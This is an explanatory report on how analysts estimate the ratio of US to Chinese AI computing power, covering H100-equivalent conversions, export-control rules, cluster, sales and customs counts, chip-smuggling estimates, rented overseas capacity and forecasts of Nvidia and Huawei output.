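# How much more AI computing power the United States has than China: the estimates and how they are made

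## What the ratio counts

AI compute is the total calculating capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Published estimates give the United States from about three times to more than 30 times as much of it as China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted roughly three American chips for every Chinese one in *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, put the lead at 31 to one, a figure it revisited in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. CSIS counted every chip once and added up several years of purchases. IFP weighted chips by speed and included only those made in 2026, assuming that no American chips reached China.

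An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. Each chip has a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and beside it stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the die with data. Either part can limit how fast the chip works. The die's calculating speed usually limits training, in which a developer adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data. Inference, which means running the finished model, has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt, which also depends on calculating speed. It then produces the answer piece by piece and must fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each piece, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on memory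 bandwidth, the rate at which data move from the memory to the die.

IFP gives several reasons why a country's total computing power matters. More compute lets its companies train larger models and try more designs. It also supports more AI firms and cloud providers, and lets them answer more queries and use more computation on each one. If AI systems come to do much of AI research, the country with more inference capacity could also improve its models faster.

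CSIS argues that the national total is the wrong measure because China needs only enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match American training runs. Its benchmark was xAI's cluster in Memphis, with about 100,000 GPUs, and it judged that China could already build one that size. But it also expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continued, and at that scale a country's total supply limits whether it can train one.

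### Owned, located or used

Anyone making an estimate has to decide which chips belong to which country. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese company. A count by ownership gives those chips to the United States, a count by location gives them to Malaysia, and a count by use gives them to China.

The research group Epoch AI has used customs records to work out where chips end up. In October 2026 it reported on its *AI chips* page that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses a broader count. It includes the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in and made at home, and also chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely. The chips abroad make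 up more than a third of its total.

Who uses the chips is probably closest to what matters for building AI, but it is also the hardest to observe. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A rented chip added to China's total also has to be subtracted from the total of its owner's country, or it will be counted twice. ChinaTalk notes that American customers could presumably rent some of the same machines.

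### Everything so far, or one year's additions

A country's installed stock is all the AI compute it has accumulated by a given date, and its annual additions are what it gains in one year. When a lead is widening, the ratio of additions is larger than the ratio of stocks, because the stocks still include chips from years when the lead was smaller.

Suppose the United States starts a year with 10 units of computing power and China with 2, a ratio of five. During the year the United States adds 20 units and China adds 1. The ratio of additions is 20, but the ratio of stocks at the end of the year is 30 to 3, or ten. This pace of growth is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

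A stock estimate also usually counts the chips that companies have sold, and not all of those are running. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which covers Epoch's sales data, explains that a chip may start work months after it is sold and that Epoch does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. ChinaTalk does not subtract them either.

### Chips, or H100-equivalents

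The simplest method is to count accelerators (AI chips) and ignore their quality. CSIS estimated, partly from projections, that the United States had 14.31 million at the end of 2025, with 13.26 million at AI laboratories and the largest data-centre operators and 1.05 million at smaller cloud companies. Its figures for China add up to about 4.6 million, though it lists the total as 4.8 million: 790,000 Nvidia A800s and H800s, 1.9 million of Nvidia's later chips for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. CSIS left out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Using the 4.6 million figure, the United States has 3.1 times as many chips as China.

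Even raw chip counts can differ widely. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, estimates that China bought about 237,500 A800s and H800s, less than a third of the CSIS figure.

The larger trouble is that a raw count treats a weak chip and a strong one as equals. Most researchers therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

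For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100, so one H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s, which together count as 223,658 H100e.

The same conversion changes the CSIS ratio a great deal. China's 4.6 million accelerators come to about 1.9 million H100e at the average weights that ChinaTalk's figures imply for each family of chips. If the average American accelerator were as fast as an H100, the American lead would be nearly eight to one instead of three to one. But the American count also includes weak chips, such as Amazon's Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of an H100's speed, according to You and colleagues.

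But H100e is a measure of calculating speed, and the H20's strength lies elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's memory bandwidth at 3.35 terabytes per second. The usual published figure for the H20 is 4.0. By bandwidth, then, one H20 is worth about 1.2 H100s, and China's H20s come to nearly 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many as before. If this one item is changed in ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, the total rises to about 4.4 million. (The sum now mixes two units, so it shows only how big the effect is.)

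The American side would gain much less from the switch. Nvidia's B300, a leading chip of the newer Blackwell generation, is worth about 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed and 2.4 by bandwidth. ChinaTalk concedes the point about its own unit when it calls the H20 "arguably more powerful than the H100" for inference.

### The rules that shaped China's chips

Nvidia designed the H20 around a US export rule that limited calculating speed much more tightly than memory bandwidth, so the chip's calculating speed is low relative to its bandwidth. China's stock of foreign chips largely reflects such rules and the products that chipmakers built to fit them.

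- October 2022: The US restricted chips that combined high calculating speed with fast connections to other chips, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but roughly the same calculating speed.
- October 2023: The US tightened the limits on speed and so barred the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024, and AMD designed a comparable chip, the MI308X.
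- December 2024: The US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Huawei had depended on imported memory for its Ascend chips.
- April 2025: The US began to require a licence for the H20, which halted sales. The same step blocked AMD's MI308X.

US officials use total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), and the H20 scores about 2,400.

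### FP8, FP4 and the size of a Blackwell

FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. With fewer bits, a chip calculates faster but makes more rounding errors. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H20, support formats down to FP8, while its Blackwell chips support formats down to FP4. How many H100s a Blackwell chip counts as therefore depends on the format. The speeds IFP lists for the version of the B300 in Nvidia's large server racks show this.

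| Measure | H100 | B300 (rack version) | B300 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| Fastest format on each chip (FP8 against FP4) | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 |

Epoch always compares chips at 8 bits, so it counts a B300 as 2.5 H100e. IFP calculated its 31-fold US lead in TPP, and by that measure its unit, the B300-equivalent, is worth about 3.8 H100e. Multiplying IFP's B300-equivalents by 3.8 to compare them with Epoch's H100e therefore overstates the computing power of the Blackwell chips by half.

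IFP's later study of Hopper exports gave two figures instead of one. It put the American lead in computing power produced in 2026 at 21 to one if companies use Blackwells at FP8, and at 49 to one if they make full use of FP4. Nearly all of the gain from FP4 goes to the American side because Huawei's chips cannot calculate in that format. The lead grows by less than the threefold difference in speed between FP8 and FP4, presumably because the American total also includes Google and Amazon chips that do not calculate in FP4.

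IFP leaned towards the lower figure for the time being. In December 2025 it knew of no company using Blackwell's full FP4 speed to train large models, and most developers had not yet moved from 16 bits to 8. It also noted that a Hopper chip can store a model in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which halves the data it has to fetch and so provides most of FP4's benefit when memory is the bottleneck. IFP therefore objected to TPP because multiplying speed by bits treats an FP4 operation as always worth half an FP8 operation, which is wrong for many tasks.

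### Measuring inference directly

Peak speed and bandwidth do not cover everything inference needs, because large models are spread over many chips that must constantly exchange data. In *Inference Performance Index*, Li (2026) therefore proposed on Epoch's behalf in November that researchers compare chips on modelled inference work, which accounts for speed, memory and communication between chips. The unit is the GB300, the rack version of the B300.

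The results are very different from H100e. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Capacity depends heavily on how the chips are connected. A GB300 in a linked group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although the silicon is of the same generation. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to chip sales and found that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

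IFP had earlier argued against multipliers of this size. Nvidia advertised a 30-fold inference advantage for Blackwell over the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. IFP attributed a factor of 2 to FP4, 3.5 to better connections between chips and 2.5 to Blackwell's higher price, which left an advantage of only about 1.7 times per dollar. The price adjustment matters to a buyer, but a count of the computing power two countries already own can leave it out, which narrows the gap between the two analyses. The remaining gap depends on the workload. IFP's experts saw little benefit from linking chips in large groups for small models or slow responses, while Li modelled long agentic tasks.

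Measuring inference by bandwidth narrows the US lead over China, because the H20s that China bought count for eight times as much as they do in H100e. Li's index widens the lead, because a GB300 counts for ten times as much as it does in H100e, and it belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the US government had refused to let Nvidia sell to China as of December 2025.

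## Counting the chips each country already has

Researchers have estimated the AI chips installed in each country in three main ways. Listing the computing clusters they can find gives a US lead of about 5 to 1, tracing chip sales to the buyers gives about 13 to 1, and following shipments through customs gives about 7 to 1. None of these methods counts all the chips that Chinese companies use, so ChinaTalk has also estimated China's total by adding up the chips from each source.

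### Clusters that researchers can find

A cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that can work on one task together. Epoch AI used public sources to compile a list of clusters, with the owner, location and chips of each. When the number of chips was unknown, Epoch often estimated it from the site's power capacity. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total computing performance of the listed clusters, about five times China's 15%.

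The list covered only about 10 to 20% of the world's AI cluster performance, so the result depends on which clusters the researchers happened to find. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, called the Chinese figures lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The true ratio would be below five if only Chinese clusters were missing, but American companies also keep many clusters private, and the sales data below suggest that the list missed even more of theirs. The list also assigns clusters to the country where they are located, although customers can use many of them remotely, as Epoch's researchers noted in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

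Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat each building's cooling units could remove, and from that how much power its servers could use. To tell whether a building was running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured blurs around the fans, which show that the fans are turning. They used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were available when each building opened, assuming that chips start work four months after they are sold. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910Bs, equivalent in total to 81,000 H100e (90% range 36,000 to 141,000).

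Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times its capacity. This is a problem for CSIS's argument that one large enough cluster would be enough for China. Horinger has more chips than CSIS's benchmark of 100,000 GPUs but less computing power, and with Colossus 2 that benchmark has since risen to more than a million H100e. The gap will not close soon if Huawei builds as expected, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100e for early 2028.

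Two sites are too few to calculate a national ratio, though. Horinger's capacity is about 3% of ChinaTalk's total for China, so anyone doing a full census would have to find dozens of other sites, many of them much smaller.

The total power capacity of data centres is easier to compare, but many of them hold ordinary servers rather than AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and just over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3. At Horinger, one group of buildings looks nearly identical to the rest from above but has too little cooling for powerful AI chips.

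### Sales and customs records

Chips can be counted from sales, without finding the data centres that hold them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, mostly from the companies' revenue. For example, China bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20s at about $12,000 each, which comes to 1.5 million chips. It then divides the chips among owners, using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Huawei's chips are assigned to China, as are the models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules.

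According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than four times as much compute as all of China.

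The hyperscalers' share is about 13 times China's, but the estimate leaves out chips on both sides. For China, it omits smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and all domestic chips except Huawei's. It also omits American owners other than the five hyperscalers, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, which both have large fleets. The data do not show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that American hyperscalers often build data centres in other countries.

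Epoch AI combined customs records, which do show location, with estimates of domestic production to get the shares mentioned earlier, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022. The American share is almost the same as the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, since the 72% covers all chips in the United States, whoever owns them, and the 71% covers five companies' chips anywhere in the world.

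Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference, but trade records also differ for legitimate reasons, such as how countries treat goods in transit. Customs records don't show remote use of chips located abroad.

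### Heim's tenfold lead

In April 2025, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND gave a ratio between these results, writing in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that the United States had "roughly 10 times" as much compute as China. He did not explain how he reached the figure, and a chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. The tenfold figure is therefore best read as a round number.

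Heim mainly argued that total compute is a better measure of AI leadership than scores on model benchmarks. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and did not think this would show that export controls had failed. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with much less can still train a competitive model if it concentrates its chips on doing so. Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make many products or serve a large market. With less compute, China would have fewer leading AI companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

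Heim also described AI systems as virtual employees. He argued that with ten times the compute, the United States could put proportionally more of them to work, in fields from drug discovery to AI research. This assumes that both countries need about the same amount of compute for the same work. If Chinese companies run more efficient models or keep their chips busier, the American advantage in useful work is smaller than its advantage in chips.

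Heim expected the shortage to affect training too if clusters kept growing. He estimated that China would need about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the 910Cs would use more energy and be harder to engineer into a working cluster. The weights Cottier and Bye used for the two chips give almost the same ratio, 3.3 to one.

### China's compute, source by source

ChinaTalk tried in April 2026 to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, including those the ownership data omit.

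| Source of chips | Estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first two rows are the most reliable because they draw largely on company reports. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the domestic chips. The other 200,000 come from at least nine smaller chipmakers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, whose 470,000 chips amount to only 70,500 H100e. All these figures use the makers' advertised speeds, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach them.

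Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the total, and here the evidence is much thinner.

#### Smuggled chips

Heim's commentary for RAND described smuggling estimates as typically in the tens of thousands of chips. Two months later, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a much higher median estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers modelled two routes into China. In one, shell companies bought small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, bought chips in bulk and sent some of them to China. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock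 of around 100,000 H100s.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own model. That model was sensitive to individual news stories. Its median for 2025 was 240,000 until US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so researchers estimated the total separately at each of these two stages.

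Their diversion estimate starts with indictments and news reports about chips that went missing or were sent towards China. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly 90% of that computing power, and neither is settled. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, though it also alleges that most of the servers went there. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The median result was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

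The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. Both inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scales up the result to include the rest. The median is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

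The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is close to the resale estimate even though the researchers gave the diversion estimate more weight. They averaged random draws from the two estimates, and a few very high draws from each raise the median of the averages.

The detection rate, meaning the share of smuggling that has come to light, affects the estimate most. The researchers used a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). At 25%, the estimate of 530,000 H100e diverted to China implies that known shipments account for roughly 130,000. If the true detection rate is 10%, the same shipments imply a total of 1.3 million, and if it is 80%, only about 165,000. These totals span most of the model's range, so better evidence on any other input would not narrow it much. The 25% is based partly on an analogy with tax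 evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch. The researchers expected a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching one repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments.

Epoch's median estimate is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but their chip counts are closer, with Epoch at 466,000 and ChinaTalk at 378,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from Epoch's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s.

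#### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips by renting them in other countries, which US rules generally permitted until November 2026. To estimate this capacity, ChinaTalk started with data centres abroad that were built for Chinese companies or reportedly serve them. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The number of chips is public for some sites, and ChinaTalk assumed a range for the others. It then applied a multiplier to account for unreported sites. The median estimate was about 1 million H100e.

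A separate analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is based on the compute left over after American laboratories have rented theirs, so it shows how much China could conceivably rent. The lower figure is based on known deals and falls within ChinaTalk's range. According to the analysis, it is the more likely figure if press reports are accurate.

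ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel long distances. This delay is a problem when a run is spread over several distant sites. Chips in a single data centre exchange data with each other over short distances, so it matters little that the engineers are in China. A reader of the newsletter suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

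### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk also estimated China's total from the work its chips do, without using the count of chips. The calculation has four steps:

- **Inference.** Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. If chips in service are busy 55% of the time, this takes 431,000 H100e.
- **Training.** Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. The starting point was the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which ChinaTalk raised by half for likely underreporting and extended to other developers. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, this takes another 128,000 H100e.
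- **Minimum stock.** Together the two come to about 558,000 H100e.
- **Total stock.** ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 is 2.8 million.

The match with the chip count is striking, but it is weak evidence because the answer depends heavily on the 20% used in the last step. Using 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million. The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 20% is meant to cover idle chips of every kind, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. Only about 270,000 H100e of compute is running at an average moment, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's answer. ChinaTalk's total requires four-fifths of China's chips to be in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service, on top of the normal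 idle time of those in use.

### The ratio at the end of 2025

The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI compute at the end of 2025. The five American hyperscalers held 71% of it, or 14.2 million H100e. China's recorded share was just over 5%, or about 1.1 million, and counting more of its other chips lowers the ratio of the hyperscalers' compute to China's.

| Chips counted for China | H100e | US hyperscalers' lead |
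|---|---|---|
| Recorded ownership | 1.1 million | 13 to 1 |
| Recorded ownership plus 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk's total, including rented chips | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |

Uncertainty about smuggling alone means the middle ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 10. The last ratio could be from 3 to 8, depending on where China's total falls in ChinaTalk's range.

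The American total is incomplete because it covers only five companies. Chips equivalent to nearly 5 million H100s belong to neither the hyperscalers nor recorded Chinese owners. Not all of these chips are American, but even if they were, the first ratio would rise only to 17.

The last ratio may also count rented chips twice, but this makes little difference. If the hyperscalers owned all of the roughly 1 million H100e that China rents, subtracting them from the American side would lower the ratio from 5.1 to 4.7.

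These figures also help explain why China's share is twice as large in the customs data as in the ownership data. Adding smuggled chips and the 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chipmakers to recorded ownership brings China to nearly 2 million H100e, about 10% of the world total, which is the same as its share in the customs data. On this count, the hyperscalers have about seven times as much computing power as China. The two shares may match partly by luck, since the customs estimate appeared ten months later and probably includes chips from 2026.

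All these stock ratios go out of date quickly. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If it grew at that rate in 2026, about 70% of the compute that existed at the end of the year would be less than a year old.

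## Estimating how much chipmakers add each year

The computing power a chipmaker adds in a year is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each one. Researchers rarely have an exact count of the chips, so they estimate it from other evidence, mostly revenue for Nvidia and the supply of parts for Huawei. They use parts for Huawei because it cannot finish more chips than its scarcest part allows.

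### US-designed chips

The 31-to-one US lead comes from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which estimates the combined output of all American chip designers. Their chips count as American even though Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the vast majority of them in Taiwan. The calculation for 2025 begins with Nvidia's sales.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
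|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips | 75% of $206.6 billion | $154.7 billion |
| Nvidia chips sold | 80% Blackwells at about $45,800, 20% H100s | 2.97 million Blackwells, 743,000 H100s |
| Nvidia's output in B300-equivalents | Blackwell = 0.71, H100 = 0.26 | 2.31 million |
| Output of all US designers | 2.31 million ÷ 0.63 | 3.67 million |

The weights in the third row are each chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by that of a B300. The 0.63 in the last row is Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging, the process that joins logic dies and memory into a finished chip. Nearly all American AI chips go through it, so IFP assumed that Nvidia's share of the computing power was also 63%.

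That last step adds 1.36 million B300-equivalents for Google, Amazon and other designers without any count of their chips. If their chips had half as much computing power per unit of packaging as Nvidia's, the American total would be 3.0 million. The estimate also depends on the assumed price of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI has since estimated the B300's price at roughly $40,000, and at that price the same revenue would correspond to 3.4 million Blackwells. IFP's total of 3.7 million Nvidia chips does look low beside Epoch AI's figure of 4.5 million for 2025.

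For 2026, IFP estimated production from growth in Nvidia's installed stock instead of from revenue. The stock was 1.02 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2024, and the 2025 chips brought it to 3.34 million. IFP assumed that it would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to 7.68 million, which means 4.34 million of new production. Dividing by 0.63 again gives 6.89 million for all American designers. Twofold growth would instead give 5.3 million, and 2.6-fold growth would give 8.5 million.

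Nvidia has grown faster than that. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would ship 5.9 million chips during the year, equivalent to 23 million H100e. IFP's figure of 4.34 million B300-equivalents is only 11 million H100e when measured by 8-bit speed, or about 16 million by TPP.

### Huawei's supply of parts

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many logic dies and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei could get. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, these were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two.

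Huawei also buys dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced factories to process 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, and thought 20,000 or fewer would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies.

Many of those dies do not work. IFP cites reports that put the yield, the share of chips without fatal defects, at 5 to 20% for Ascends and a likely 60 to 80% for Blackwells. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give SMIC a yield of less than 50%, against 90% for TSMC with similar technology. Yield varies with the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

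yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² smartphone chip with a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 0.7^(800/137), or 12%. The lower yield of large dies may explain why Huawei chose smaller ones for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 mm², and 35% for the 950's, which measure about 400 mm².

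Patel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that memory, not logic dies, was the bottleneck. China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing restrictions in December 2024 and enforcing them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's main HBM maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

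They therefore forecast that Huawei would have dies for almost 1.5 million chips in 2025 but finish only 805,000. They expected output to fall to 300,000 or less in 2026 unless China smuggled in more memory. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips that year.

### The forecasts against 2026

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, published its own forecast in December 2025, in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis estimated up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. In the SemiAnalysis post, by Patel and colleagues, the finished-chip figure is for 2026. The year matters because McGuire based his median case on the highest public estimates he knew of for 2025, up to 400,000 chips, and doubled it to get a high case.

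| McGuire's assumptions | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei's chip count grows fivefold while Nvidia's little more than doubles, but Huawei's share of computing power still falls because its performance per chip drops while Nvidia's rises. McGuire assumed that Huawei would move from the 910C, with a TPP of about 12,000, to the 950, with about 8,000. He also assumed that Nvidia would introduce a much faster chip each year, with each new chip making up 20% of Nvidia's production in its first year and 80% in its second.

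Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's high case and is four times the 200,000 that the US Commerce Department had predicted. The market researcher IDC counted 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two cases. Epoch AI's breakdown by memory source shows how Huawei avoided the predicted fall.

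| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

The last column is each number multiplied by the chip's speed relative to an H100, which is 0.51 for the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C. It adds up to 867,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million, and at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges the share is at most 6%. By the same method, Huawei's share was about 6% in 2025, so it fell even though Huawei's chip production nearly doubled.

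IFP reports that SemiAnalysis forecasts a fall from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026. At 3.8 H100e each, that is about 555,000 H100e in 2025 and 236,000 in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 880,000 H100e. Converting at 3.8 is accurate here, though not for Blackwells, because an Ascend's value relative to an H100 is the same whether measured by TPP or in H100e.

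SemiAnalysis was close on the number of chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, though each 950DT in Epoch AI's estimate uses only four stacks, half as many as a 910C. It was mainly wrong about the other sources of memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for running large models at scale, but Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage of inference, where bandwidth matters less. The stockpile of foreign memory also lasted longer than they expected.

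These numbers are little help in estimating how many AI chips China can make without foreign parts. According to IFP, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip as of October 2025 had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile in 2026. Epoch AI's figure for smuggled memory is speculative because it is based on unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied China.

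### Could the gap be smaller?

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of its 910C chips, for a total of about 290 H100e. Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s has about 180 H100e. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips in late 2026.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire replied that his government analyses had already assumed Huawei could link chips without losing performance, and that the number of systems it could build was what mattered. In his high case for CFR, Huawei's chips would fill fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. Linking can help Huawei use more of its chips' speed, but the calculation of total compute already counts every chip at full speed.

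The larger systems may not reach that speed. Epoch AI notes that Huawei cannot connect thousands of chips to one another at full speed, so data going to distant chips may have to pass through congested links. The design could suit models made of many small "experts", which exchange short messages, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to check this.

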